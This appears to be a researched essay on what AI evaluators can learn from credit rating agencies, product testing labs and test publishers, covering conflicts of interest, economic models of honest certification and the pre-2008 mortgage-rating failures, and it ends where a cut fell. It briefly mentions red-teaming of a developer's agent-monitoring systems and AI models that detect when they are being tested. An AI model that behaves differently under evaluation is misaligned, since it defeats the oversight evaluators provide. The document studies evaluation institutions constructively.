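# Lessons from credit raters, product testing labs and test publishers for AI evaluators

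## What AI evaluators and older raters have in common

An AI evaluator is an organization outside the companies that build AI systems. It tests those systems or reviews how their developers handle safety, and reports to people who cannot check for themselves. But according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), frontier AI companies largely control what gets assessed, who runs the tests, who pays, what reaches the public and how people interpret the results.

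Other industries have had arrangements like this for much longer. Bond sellers pay credit rating agencies to grade their bonds, and kettle makers pay laboratories to certify their kettles. Some of these industries have failed badly, some have done decent work for decades, and several have tried to fix the arrangement and left a record of how that went. Their history is useful because AI evaluation is still too young to have much of its own.

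### Rated firm, rater and reader

Every rating involves a rated firm, a rater and a reader. The rated firm makes what the rater judges, and may be a bond issuer, an appliance manufacturer, a software vendor or an AI developer. The reader relies on the judgment, and may be an investor, a shopper, a university, a regulator or the public. The reader needs the judgment most, but the rated firm has the facts and very often pays for the rating.

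People need raters because they often can't spot a product's defects themselves, or can spot them only after the damage is done. A shopper can't see the wiring inside a toaster, and opening it up wouldn't help someone who doesn't know what safe wiring looks like. An investor learns that a bond was bad when the payments stop. Mandatory approval of drugs before sale likewise came only after the sulfanilamide disaster of 1937, in which a medicine killed more than 100 people, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes.

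Advanced AI has both problems, because many of the facts that bear on its safety are confidential, often for good reason, and require expertise to interpret. Brundage and colleagues add that public information rarely lets an outsider tell whether a developer softened or withheld a bad result.

The developer knows its own system best, and NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a US government report on AI accountability, acknowledges that a firm's access to the relevant material helps it assess itself. But firms that judge themselves may be more forgiving than outsiders. The engineers' association IEEE told NTIA that letting developers certify their own software "is a clear conflict of interest." A conflict of interest is a tie of money, career or relationship that gives a rater reason to favour one result, and that reason is especially strong when the rater made the product.

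Rated firms can want an outside judge too. Without one, a careless developer can make the same safety claims as a careful one while spending less on safety work. Distrust also spreads between firms, and Brundage and colleagues note that it reached companies across the industry after the Chinese milk scandal of 2008.

### What an AI evaluator does

AI evaluators do several kinds of work, and the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has done most of them. An evaluator may test a model, for instance by giving it long software tasks and recording which ones it completes. It may review a developer's safety report to judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Or it may inspect the developer's practices and defences. In March 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models. The same month, METR described how one of its staff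 spent three weeks attacking part of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

Generating facts and analysing evidence call for different people. Buck, a member of the AI safety group Redwood Research who posts on the forum LessWrong, draws this distinction and doubts that one organization should do both. Someone who breaks into computer systems for a living, for example, has no special skill at weighing a forty-step argument about risk. Buck also thinks outsiders will need to produce only a small share of the relevant facts, with the company reporting the rest. If that is right, much of an evaluator's work will be judging evidence from the company it is rating.

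Buck also draws a distinction that applies well beyond AI. A rater can publish the facts that led to its conclusion, or it can examine private facts and publish only the conclusion. Buck calls the second practice "evidence-laundering", without meaning it as an insult. It is often the main reason to have a rater, because it lets a firm prove something without revealing its secrets. But readers must then rely entirely on the rater's honesty and competence.

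### Why the evaluator depends on the developer

A warning about an AI model would do the most good before the model is released. But evaluators can't buy an unreleased model the way a consumer magazine can buy a toaster, so they need the developer to give them access.

An evaluator may need the developer to provide a version of the model without safeguards to find the worst it could do. It also needs incident reports, decision logs and interviews with staff to judge whether the company follows its own rules. Brundage and colleagues found that as of December 2025 most evaluators got only "black-box" access, which let them send inputs to a model and read its outputs but not see its inner workings. Developers who gave more access usually did so under one-off confidential contracts, and the evaluator then has to guard what it learns. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes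 six levels of secrecy. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with.

A developer can also leave an evaluator without what it needs, even if it refuses nothing. In the spring of 2026, as OpenAI prepared GPT-5.5, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, could not properly test the final configuration of the model's safeguards. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) pointed out that this left the public to rely on OpenAI's word. Embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside a developer with nearly the same access as employees, are meant to close such gaps. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that at least one group in OpenAI's first round had to involve the company before any substantive talk with an employee who was not on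 a pre-approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

### The parts of independence

A rater can be independent in some respects but not others, so it is more useful to consider each respect separately than to label the rater independent or not, as people tend to do.

Money gets the most attention. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very loosely, that an audit at the level of the best current practice costs $300,000 to $600,000, and a deeper one $1 million or more. The rated firm can easily pay that, but few readers could. Many evaluators are small, which, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, leaves them vulnerable to financial dependence on the companies they assess. Banning fees that depend on the result only partly helps, because the evaluator may still hope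 for the next contract. As a rule of thumb, accountants start to worry when one client supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. There are so few frontier developers that a specialist AI evaluator would struggle to stay under either figure. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it uses a large amount of free access to their models.

A firm that picks its own rater can pick a lenient one, even if someone else pays. It can also get opinions from several raters and use only the most favourable, a practice known as rating shopping. Brundage and colleagues say that letting companies choose their auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries.

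Control of scope also matters, meaning who decides what the rater looks at and how. A company that defines the scope narrowly can technically keep its promises while leaving out the serious risks. Control of equipment can have a similar effect, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) shows with twelve African evaluation projects. Some of the teams designed their own tests but did not control the computing power, data, funding and model access that the tests depended on, and none of those teams achieved more than partial independence. Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote new test tasks on fraud and phishing for an international exercise in 2025, but there is no record that it ran the models.

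Whoever controls publication decides whether a finding reaches the reader. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records the terms OpenAI set for evaluators of GPT-5. Evaluators could publish freely on tests they ran independently on the released product. Tests before release took place under a non-disclosure agreement, and evaluators needed OpenAI's approval before publishing on them, so that the company could protect confidential information.

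Personal ties are the hardest conflicts of interest to control by contract. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that evaluators may soften their findings if they grow close to the developer's staff, and suggests rotating people between assignments. Many of the experts best able to judge a frontier AI company own shares in one, often because they used to work there. Brundage and colleagues would bar an audit's leader from directly holding stock in the company under review and require the rest of the team to disclose any they hold. Shared convictions can also look like a tie. Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk.

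METR's early history shows that an evaluator can have some of these parts without the others. It took no company money, but its first tests of GPT-4 and Claude ran under non-disclosure agreements that gave it neither the right nor the duty to tell outsiders what it found. In a statement that *Clarifying METR's auditing role* reproduces, METR itself concluded that nobody should regard it as having audited those models.

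### Rating, certification, accreditation and audit

That disclaimer turned on the word "audited", and the neighbouring terms need the same care.

A rating places something on a scale, as when a consumer magazine gives a washing machine four stars out of five. Certification is a yes-or-no judgment of whether a product meets a written standard, and the safety mark on the underside of a kettle is an example. It is called third-party certification when an outside body confirms that the product complies, and self-certification when the maker simply declares it.

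Accreditation is formal recognition by a higher body that a rater, such as a laboratory or certifier, is competent and impartial. If a national body has inspected a medical laboratory and approved its methods, patients who have blood tests there rely on that accreditation, usually without knowing it.

An audit examines an organization's records and claims to find out whether they are accurate or whether the organization meets a standard. For example, an accountant might audit a charity's books each year.

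AI evaluation has plenty of tests and a growing number of reviews, but few agreed standards to certify against. NTIA expected that without such standards, an AI audit would often become an analysis of many factors instead of a clear yes or no. The conclusion of such an audit means very little unless the reader knows what the auditor looked at and how. Accreditation of AI evaluators is mostly a proposal, although some US states have begun to legislate for something close to it.

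### The precedents and the questions to ask of them

The older industries differ widely in how they handle this. Credit rating agencies such as Moody's judge bonds, and the issuers pay for most of the ratings. In the Indian state of Gujarat, private auditors measure pollution from factories, and an experiment there changed who picked the auditors and who paid them. Consumer Reports in the United States, Which? in Britain and Stiftung Warentest in Germany test consumer products with money from readers and, in the German case, also from the state. Energy Star, an American label for efficient appliances, first relied on manufacturers' own declarations and later required outside certification. UL, founded as Underwriters Laboratories, certifies the safety of products for manufacturers who pay it. Commercial laboratories check software and encryption products against the security standards Common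 Criteria and FIPS 140, and the vendors pay them too. Accreditation bodies oversee testing laboratories of every kind, in part by having many of them measure the same sample. Publishers of admission tests keep their questions secret, though some laws force them to disclose a portion. Professional associations write standards for such tests, and independent reviewers publish criticism of the tests.

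Five questions bring out what matters in each case:

1. Who pays the rater?
2. Who chooses the rater?
3. Who decides what gets published?
4. Who checks the rater's work?
5. What happens to a rater that turns out to be wrong?

The last two are easy to neglect. American accounting already had famous firms and detailed rules when the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, and Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed too. Congress then created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies and punish those that broke the rules. AI evaluators have no such board, though Brundage and colleagues want one.

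### Where the comparison is weakest

Anyone can check a credit rating agency's record by waiting some years and counting how many of its top-rated bonds defaulted, or check a refrigerator's energy label by plugging the refrigerator into a meter. Much of what AI evaluators assess has no such agreed outcome. If an evaluator reports that a developer is unlikely to lose control of its systems, and nothing goes wrong for three years, the evaluator may have been right or the developer may have been lucky. Three years without an incident is little evidence of which explanation is correct.

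Repeating a measurement is also harder with AI. Developers change their systems so often that, according to Brundage and colleagues, an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, so evaluators have to guess how the same model would behave elsewhere, as Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes. A high test score does not necessarily mean that a model is dangerous. A discussion summarized by UK AISI, the British institute that tested GPT-5.5, included the remark that evaluations do not always measure risk.

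Buck argues that this leaves evaluators with an awkward choice. They can assess the risk a developer poses today, which may stay trivial until shortly before it becomes severe, or whether the developer is on course to handle later risks, which requires contested assumptions about the future. Readers have little to check either assessment against.

Some AI evaluations are easier to check than others. A flaw in a monitoring system either exists or doesn't, and a second team can look for it. Anyone with the same model and the same questions can reproduce a benchmark score. The record of laboratories and product testers applies fairly directly to this kind of work, but much less directly to a general verdict that a company is safe.

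## When a rater paid by the rated firm has reason to be honest

A rater paid by the firms it judges can often earn more by flattering them. Yet Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, observes that known cases of bought certificates are fairly rare. Economists have built models to explain when honesty is profitable. In these models, a rater can fail its readers by lying or by telling them almost nothing, even if what it says is true. Competition between raters tends to make them reveal more, but it also tends to encourage lying.

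### A certificate that says nothing

In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) asks how much a certifier without competitors would choose to reveal. In his model, sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Sellers may refuse the test, but buyers can see who refused, and sellers who take it can't hide the result. The certifier tests perfectly, never lies and charges everyone the same fee. It can choose only how much detail to publish.

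Suppose goods vary in quality, and their value to buyers is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Without a certifier, buyers can't tell the goods apart and pay the average, 1/2. Now a certifier charges 1/2 for a certificate that shows only that the seller bought one. Buyers presume that any good without a certificate is worthless, so a seller who refuses gets 0. If every seller buys the certificate, certified goods are still worth 1/2 on average, and buyers pay 1/2 for them. Each seller hands that 1/2 to the certifier and keeps nothing, but would do no better by refusing. The certifier takes the whole gain from trade without giving buyers any new information.

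The argument depends heavily on buyers' presumption that uncertified goods are worthless. Celik and Strausz (2026) show in *Informative Certification* that this presumption can be correct, since it holds if only sellers of worthless goods forgo certification.

A certifier could instead report the exact quality for a fee, but owners of poor goods wouldn't pay it. In Strausz's version of the same market, if testing costs nothing, the most profitable flat fee for exact reports is 1/4. Only the better half of sellers pay it, so the certifier earns 1/8 per seller on average, a quarter of what it would earn by revealing nothing about quality.

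This depends on the flat fee. *Certification and Market Transparency* (Stahl and Strausz, 2017) shows that a certifier that can charge more for better certificates could reveal everything without losing income. But a rater that earns more from good grades also has a reason to give them.

The certifier's profit also depends on whether sellers know their own quality. According to *How to Sell Hard Information* (Haghpanah, Ali and colleagues, 2020), Lizzeri's certifier would earn nothing from sellers who don't. But if buyers can't see whether a test took place, the certifier can profit from these sellers, because they are tempted to pay for the chance of a good result.

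*Selling Evidence Bit by Bit* (Haghpanah, Lin and Siegel, 2026) gives the example of a plot of land that has a 3/4 chance of being stable enough for a house. If stable, it is worth 1. An engineer selling a single report can be sure of a sale only at a price below 3/16. But suppose the land is stable if it has no sinkholes or if the soil is compact enough, each with probability 1/2. The engineer can then sell separate reports on sinkholes and compaction for just under 1/8 each, and the owner will always buy both, for a total of almost 1/4. The engineer now reveals everything, which is the opposite of Lizzeri's result. This still creates no value for the owner or the buyers, because the average price of the land stays the same. So a certification business can be profitable without that being good evidence that certification helps anyone.

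Certification can do more good when sellers choose the quality of their products. Albano and Lizzeri (2001) found in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* that a certifier raises quality in this case, though not to the level buyers would get if they were fully informed.

### What competition changes

Suppose a rival to the silent certifier offers exact reports for a fee of 0.1. Even if the silent certifier cuts its fee to zero, it will lose the best sellers, because a good worth 0.9 sells for 0.9 with an exact report and only for the average value of the unreported goods without one. As the best sellers leave, that average falls, and the next best leave too. The process stops at a quality of 0.2, where a seller nets 0.1 either way. If competition pushes the fee for exact reports towards zero, the cutoff also falls towards zero, and buyers learn the exact quality of almost every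 good.

Lizzeri says only that competition "can lead to" full revelation. The argument above assumes cheap tests, buyers who know what each certifier discloses and draw the right conclusions, sellers who can't hide a bad result, and certifiers who never lie. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) drops several of these assumptions. In its model, rating agencies may understate risk to win business, bond issuers may buy only the most favourable ratings, and some investors take ratings at face value. Competition can then make the market less efficient.

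### What a reputation is worth

When a rater can lie, its main reason to be honest is that it could lose future business if readers discover its errors. Economists call this reputational discipline, and its strength is easy to calculate.

Say the rater earns a profit of π each year as long as readers trust it. It values a dollar next year at a fraction δ of a dollar today, which is called the discount factor. Its future profits are then worth δπ + δ²π + δ³π and so on, which adds up to δπ/(1 − δ). Inflating a rating brings a one-time gain of g. With probability p, readers find out and the rater loses all those future profits. Inflating therefore pays unless

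g ≤ p × δπ/(1 − δ)

With π = 1 and δ = 0.9, the rater's future business is worth nine years' profit. If the chance of discovery is 0.2, the expected loss from inflating a rating is 1.8, so a gain of 3 is enough to make the rater inflate. The chance of discovery would have to rise to 1/3 to deter it. This threshold is the same whether the rater plans to inflate once or every year.

The threshold is quite sensitive to how well and how quickly readers catch mistakes:

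| Change to the example | Largest gain the rater would refuse |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 |
| Discovery is certain | 9 |
| The chance of discovery is 2% | 0.18 |
| Discovery comes five years later | 1.06 |
| Readers also wrongly condemn an honest rater 10% of the time | 0.47 |

In the last case honesty protects the rater less, and it also has a less valuable future to protect.

### Bribes, fees and the number of raters

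Strausz asks when a certifier will resist capture, a deal in which the rated firm pays for a false certificate. In his model, buyers always discover the truth after using the product and never again trust a certifier that has lied.

He uses the same market, where quality ranges from 0 to 1 and an honest certificate, sold for a flat fee f, states it exactly. An honest certificate isn't worth buying for sellers with quality below 2f, and their goods sell for f without one. A false certificate of top quality would raise the price to 1, so these sellers will pay a bribe of up to 1 − f.

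The certifier may not get the full value of the bribe. Arthur Andersen allegedly received lucrative side business from Enron, a less efficient payment than cash. Sony Pictures, by contrast, invented reviews of its own films, so no value was lost in paying a certifier. It had to pay a $325,000 fine in 2002. A certifier may also cheat just to save the cost of testing. Strausz gives the example of a German laboratory whose 40,000 unreliable tests for mad cow disease led the government to recall the meat of 26,000 cattle.

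Strausz's condition for honesty is the inequality above when discovery is certain. The bribe is the gain, and the income from honest certificates is the profit at risk. Suppose again that δ = 0.9, that testing is free, and that the certifier gets the bribe's full value. A single certifier will then stay honest at any fee between about 0.13 and 0.42. Below 0.13, the bribe is worth more than the future profit from honesty. If two certifiers split the market evenly, no fee will keep them honest, because each has half as much future business to lose while the bribe is as large as before.

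This is why Strausz concludes that honest certification needs fees well above cost and tends towards monopoly. He also shows that the fee may have to exceed what a monopolist would otherwise charge. In this example, that happens only in a narrow range, when δ is between about 0.854 and 0.857.

The same reasoning explains why sellers use outside certifiers instead of building their own reputations. A certifier that takes a bribe gains from only one seller but risks losing the future business of many.

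The assumption that inflated certificates are certain to be discovered is optimistic. Stolper studies a certifier that keeps issuing some of them in equilibrium, so a certifier captured by the firms that pay it may never face a scandal that puts it out of business.

### When reputation is not enough

After the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies argued that they would never have risked their reputations by knowingly inflating ratings. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) tested that argument in a model and found that it holds only if a large enough share of an agency's income comes from sources other than rating complex products.

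Jeon and Lovo (2013) explain in *Credit Rating Industry* that investors aren't sure whether a rating agency is committed to telling the truth, and that the more they believe it is, the more the agency can charge for a high rating. A project with a low rating doesn't go ahead and brings in no fee. If most of the agency's income comes from ratings of this kind, it will build a reputation for honesty and then use it to sell inflated ratings. Other income gives the agency a reason to stay honest, because a scandal would put that income at risk too. But it has to come from other clients. The extra work Enron gave Andersen, for example, was allegedly a bribe. Mathis and colleagues propose a "platform-pays" model, in which a central platform hires and pays the rater instead of the issuer doing so.

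A rater also has less reason to be honest when its readers trust it readily. Bolton and colleagues find more inflation when more investors take ratings at face value and when agencies expect to lose less from a scandal. Both conditions are more likely in a boom. Investors who aren't fooled can also contribute to inflation. Jeon and Lovo point out that regulations restrict some institutions to highly rated bonds, so those institutions will want a high rating whether or not it is accurate. Bolton and colleagues suggest making issuers pay before they learn their rating and requiring agencies to disclose every rating they produce.

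*Ratings quality over the business cycle* (Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, 2013) also predicts that ratings will be worst in good times. In their model, an agency is less accurate when fee income is high, when competition for analysts is tough and when few securities are likely to default. When defaults are rare, a bad rating is unlikely to be discovered.

A rater that cares a great deal about its reputation may still mislead readers. Mariano, writing for the economics site VoxEU, argues that worrying about reputation is different from worrying about reliable ratings. A rater that wants to look well informed but doubts its own evidence will tend to repeat what everyone already believes, because that is the safest way to turn out right. Jeon and Lovo describe a model in which a new rater must build a reputation by a deadline to survive, and that pressure stops readers from believing its ratings are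 truthful.

Cole and Cooley are more optimistic in *Rating Agencies*. In their model, reputation keeps ratings sound even when issuers pay, although some distortion remains because issuers don't have to reveal the ratings they buy. They blame regulators' reliance on ratings more than the fact that issuers pay for them. The models can't settle this disagreement on their own, because they assume how often readers notice a bad rating and how harshly those readers react.

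### Who should pay

Stahl and Strausz conclude that a rater that never lies serves readers better when the rated firm pays for the rating than when readers do.

Suppose a good heater is worth $100 to a buyer and costs $70 to make, while a bad one is worth $20 and costs nothing. Half the sellers have good heaters. Buyers who can't tell the difference will pay at most $60, so good heaters disappear from the market.

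If sellers can buy certificates, the seller of a good heater will pay up to $30 for one and sell the heater for $100. The seller of a bad heater won't buy one, and buyers will infer that a heater without a certificate is bad. They learn the quality of both heaters although the certifier tested only one.

If buyers pay instead, they learn nothing from a missing certificate. Sellers of bad heaters will sometimes ask a high price and hope that nobody checks, and buyers will sometimes check. Some buyers overpay and some sales fall through. Buyers want the certifier's reports most when they are most uncertain, so the certifier sets a price that keeps them as uncertain as possible without driving good heaters out of the market.

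A large enough subsidy for the tests changes the answer. It lets buyers check often enough to deter overcharging, and society spends less on testing because buyers don't need to check every time. Stahl and Strausz use this argument to defend consumer magazines that sell test results to readers and also receive donations or state money.

Stahl and Strausz's argument doesn't show that rated firms should pay when raters can be bribed, and they don't claim it does. They say that moving credit ratings to a reader-pays model makes sense only if capture is significantly worse when issuers pay. They add that agencies rating complex securities depend on the issuer for information under either model.

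### How well the models fit AI evaluation

Lizzeri's certifier has power because buyers assume the worst about any seller who refuses a test. AI evaluators have much less of this power, since people readily use AI models without asking who tested them. A developer loses little by turning an evaluator away, so it is hard for the evaluator to insist on a fee or the right to publish. There is still a danger of a certificate that reveals little. If a developer announces that outsiders tested its model but publishes none of their findings, readers learn little except that the developer agreed to the test.

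Developers also don't fully know what their own models can do, so much of an evaluation's value comes from finding out something new. Celik and Strausz model this kind of certification and find that a monopoly certifier reveals everything the seller already knows but holds back on producing new test data. It holds back because better tests for doubtful sellers would also attract confident ones, who would then need a discount to keep choosing the more expensive contract. The model requires the certifier to publish its results, which AI evaluators often can't do, but it suggests that a lone evaluator might test too little even if it were completely honest.

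The small number of frontier developers makes reputational discipline much weaker. Suppose an honest but harsh report would permanently cost an evaluator a client that supplies a share s of its profits. If the evaluator is honest, it keeps 1 − s of its future income. If it flatters the client, it keeps all of that income unless it is discovered, which happens with probability p and leaves it with nothing. Honesty therefore pays only if s is no larger than p, however patient the evaluator is and however much it earns. An evaluator with three equal clients has a financial reason to stay honest only if the chance of discovery is at least one in three. If the chance is 20%, it has a reason to be honest about a client supplying 15% of its income, the upper end of the accountants' rule of thumb, but not about one supplying a third.

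False claims about benchmark scores or security flaws are risky because others can check them. For general verdicts on a developer's safety, the chance of discovery is probably well below 20%. If it is 2%, a gain of less than a fifth of a year's profit is enough to make inflating the verdict profitable. Honest evaluators can also miss a problem and be blamed when it is discovered, which further weakens the incentive to be honest. The models of credit ratings in a boom seem closest to this situation, since failures are rare in a boom and experts are in demand elsewhere.

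Refusing fees, as METR does, removes only part of the problem, because an evaluator can also depend on a developer for access. The calculation for clients still applies if s is the share of the evaluator's useful work that depends on one developer's goodwill. A harsh report puts that share at risk even if the developer pays nothing. Changing who pays would leave this dependence in place, as it does for complex securities.

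These models all assume that raters care mainly about income or reputation. People who join a nonprofit evaluator to prevent disasters may turn down gains that would tempt a commercial laboratory. But they may also persuade themselves that softening one report is justified if it lets them work on the next one, particularly if they believe a less careful evaluator would replace them.

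## Payment by the bond issuer: credit ratings before 2008

A bond is a loan that investors can buy and sell, and a credit rating is a letter grade for the chance that the borrower will repay it. On Standard & Poor's (S&P) scale, AAA is the best grade, anything from BBB- up is "investment grade", and anything lower is speculative, or "junk". Investors paid for these grades for about sixty years, until rating agencies began charging the bond issuers instead in the early 1970s.

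### From selling manuals to charging issuers

John Moody published the first public bond ratings, mostly of railroad bonds, in 1909. According to Mercatus Center's *A Brief History of Credit Rating Agencies*, three competitors had entered the market by 1924, and all of them sold their ratings to investors in thick manuals.

This business was vulnerable because a rating is only a few letters long and easy to pass on. Bush's *Dealing with the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies* (2022) describes investors who avoided paying by photocopying ratings or inferring them from bond prices. Bond markets were also growing more complex, and the agencies said subscriptions no longer paid for the staff they needed.

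Issuers could afford much more. If a good rating cuts the interest on a $100 million bond by a tenth of a percentage point, the issuer saves $100,000 a year. And once the issuer has paid, the agency can give the rating to everyone for free, so copying stops being a problem.

Charging issuers also helped agencies get confidential information. Before 1970 their analysts used the same public information as everyone else, and Bush notes that their ratings did no better than other measures of risk. So the agencies had respectable reasons to start charging issuers. One was access to information, for which AI evaluators also depend on developers.

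Moody's began charging corporate issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. By 2011, 99% of the outstanding ratings from officially recognized US agencies were issued under the issuer-pays model.

### How ratings became compulsory

By then, regulators had given issuers another reason to pay. In 1936 a federal bank regulator barred banks from buying bonds that "recognized rating manuals" classed as speculative. Insurance and pension regulators later adopted similar rules. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, decided to use ratings to set how much capital brokers had to hold against their bonds. It worried that a bogus agency might sell AAA grades to anyone, so it recognized only Moody's, S&P and Fitch. It added just four firms over the next 25 years, but mergers had reduced the list to the original three by the end of 2000.

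The rules made high ratings financially valuable to banks. According to the Mercatus Center, a bank holding mortgage securities rated AA or better needed capital worth 1.6% of their value, compared with 4% for lower-rated ones. On $100 million of securities, the higher rating freed $2.4 million for other uses.

According to Bradshaw's *Credit Rating Agencies* (2021), the legal scholar Frank Partnoy calls this arrangement a "regulatory license". Issuers were buying permission to sell to banks, insurers and pension funds, and that permission was valuable whether or not the agency's analysis was good. Generous ratings also suited many investors, since they could then buy bonds with higher yields.

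### How risky mortgages became AAA bonds

An investment bank can buy thousands of home loans, pool them and sell bonds, called residential mortgage-backed securities, that are backed by the borrowers' payments. The bank divides the bonds into layers, called tranches. The junior layer takes the first losses and earns the most interest. The senior layer loses money only after the junior layer has lost everything, so it can be much safer than the average loan in the pool.

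How much safer the senior layer is depends on whether the loans default together. In a pool of 100 equal loans, each with a 10% chance of default, a junior layer might absorb the first 20 defaults. If the defaults are independent, the chance of more than 20 is about 0.1%, so the senior layer, which is 80% of the pool, looks almost riskless.

If there is also a 10% chance of a slump in which 40% of the loans default, the default rate without a slump must be about 6.7% to keep the average at 10%, since 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 6.7% = 10%. The senior layer almost always loses money in a slump and almost never does otherwise. Its chance of a loss is therefore about 10%, a hundred times higher than before, even though each loan is no riskier.

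The junior layer would have to absorb the first 51 defaults to bring that chance back down to 0.1%, so the bank could sell only 49% of the pool at the top grade instead of 80%. The rater's assumption about how loans default together was therefore worth a lot of money to the issuer. It was also very hard to check, because in years without a slump the loans in the dangerous pool default less often than those in the safe one.

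Before the crisis, the agencies gave AAA ratings to between 80% and 95% of a typical deal backed by subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit, or by slightly safer Alt-A mortgages. The lower-rated layers were harder to sell, so banks bought BBB layers from many deals, pooled them and divided the pool into new layers, creating a collateralized debt obligation, or CDO. The agencies rated about 80% of CDO securities AAA, according to *The CDO Machine*, part of the 2011 report by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the crisis. The agencies believed that if one BBB layer failed, another was very unlikely to fail at the same time.

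The same example shows how much depended on that belief. If each pool has a middle layer that absorbs defaults 21 to 30, the possibility of a slump gives that layer about a 10% chance of a loss. A CDO made of 100 such layers from different cities looks just like the original pool, with 100 items that each have a 10% chance of failing. If they fail independently, a junior layer covering the first 20 failures again leaves the senior layer with a 0.1% risk of a loss. But a national slump produces about 40 defaults in every pool and wipes out nearly all the middle layers at once. The CDO's senior layer then loses almost everything, whereas the senior layer of a single pool would lose about a quarter of its value, even if the defaulted loans were worth nothing.

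Real CDOs were even less diversified than these imaginary ones. *Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) found that, on average, 70% of a CDO's securities were backed by home loans and another 19% were layers of other CDOs backed by housing. About three quarters of the mortgages dated from 2005 and 2006.

### Commercial pressure inside the agencies

Moody's alone rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage-backed securities and $736 billion of CDOs between 2000 and 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*. Senator Carl Levin told a 2010 hearing of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that the three big agencies had increased their annual revenue from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, mostly by rating complex products. The commission found that such products supplied a third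 of Moody's revenue in 2000 and 44% in 2006.

Much of this business came from a few investment banks. Twelve banks had arranged about 80% of the subprime deals that SEC staff sampled. An agency that offended one of these banks could lose a whole series of deals. Ordinary bonds, by contrast, are issued by thousands of companies, most of which need a rating only now and then.

The banks made sure the agencies knew they could lose business to a competitor. In a 2004 email published by Senate investigators, an S&P employee reported that the agency had just lost a huge deal to Moody's because S&P demanded a much thicker junior layer. In another, from 2006, a UBS banker warned S&P that a stricter method would destroy S&P's mortgage business and might push UBS towards Moody's and Fitch. Richard Michalek, a former Moody's analyst, told the commission that the threat of losing business to a competitor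 influenced the agency even when no one acted on it.

In 2003 the SEC concluded that influence from issuers caused no significant conflicts of interest, because the agencies had policies to control it. Bush lists some of these policies, such as fixed fee schedules and rating decisions by committee. Congress did not give the SEC the power to register and examine the agencies until 2006, and even then the law barred it from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them.

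SEC (2008) examiners spent ten months inside the three big agencies and found much weaker controls than the agencies' policies suggested. None of the agencies had comprehensive written procedures for rating mortgage securities and CDOs. They did not always record why they had departed from their own models, or even who had taken part in a rating. One analyst complained that the firm's model missed half the risk in a deal, but added that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it." The agencies were less thorough in monitoring existing ratings than in producing new ones. At some agencies, people who worked on ratings also joined discussions about fees, despite rules against it.

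The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2011), in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, went further than the SEC and concluded that analysts at Moody's and S&P knew about the growing risks in the mortgage market, and that accurate ratings would have cut their employers' profits by slowing the flow of deals. By 2006 both agencies had revised their models for new mortgage securities, but they did not use them to retest the securities they had already rated. They also hired too few people to keep up with the work, despite record profits. An agency can inflate its ratings by failing to retest securities, even without any analyst deliberately lying.

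### The downgrades and the settlements

House prices began to fall in 2006, and borrowers across the country defaulted at the same time. Moody's and S&P started downgrading mortgage securities in large numbers in July 2007. On one day in January 2008, S&P downgraded or put on warning more than 6,300 mortgage-backed securities and 1,900 CDOs. Benmelech and Dlugosz counted 36,346 layers that Moody's downgraded in 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of which had been rated AAA.

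The securities from 2006 did especially badly. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA that year. The Senate subcommittee reported that over 90% of the AAA ratings on subprime securities from 2006 and 2007 were eventually downgraded to junk.

The rules that had made ratings so valuable now made the downgrades more damaging, because they forced some institutions to sell securities that were no longer investment grade. The Senate subcommittee thought that the mass downgrades, perhaps more than any other single event, had triggered the crisis. The commission blamed the agencies heavily, but also regulators, reckless lending, excessive borrowing by banks, and investors who "blindly relied" on ratings.

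The Justice Department sued S&P in 2013, alleging that the agency had inflated its ratings to protect its revenue and market share. S&P settled in 2015 for $1.375 billion, and paid another $125 million to California's public pension fund. Moody's settled a similar case with the department and several states in 2017 for almost $864 million. Neither case ended in a finding of fraud.

These were large sums, but readers did not punish the agencies in the way the theory of reputational discipline predicts. Moody's had a profit margin of 49% in 2017, the year of its settlement, and the same three agencies accounted for 95% of outstanding bond ratings in 2019. Bradshaw's "regulatory license" helps explain this, because an issuer who needs a recognized rating has few other agencies to choose from.

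### Did payment inflate the ratings?

The official inquiries show that agencies faced commercial pressure and that their ratings were badly wrong, but these facts don't prove that the pressure caused the errors. Economists have looked for evidence that it did by comparing similar bonds rated under different degrees of pressure.

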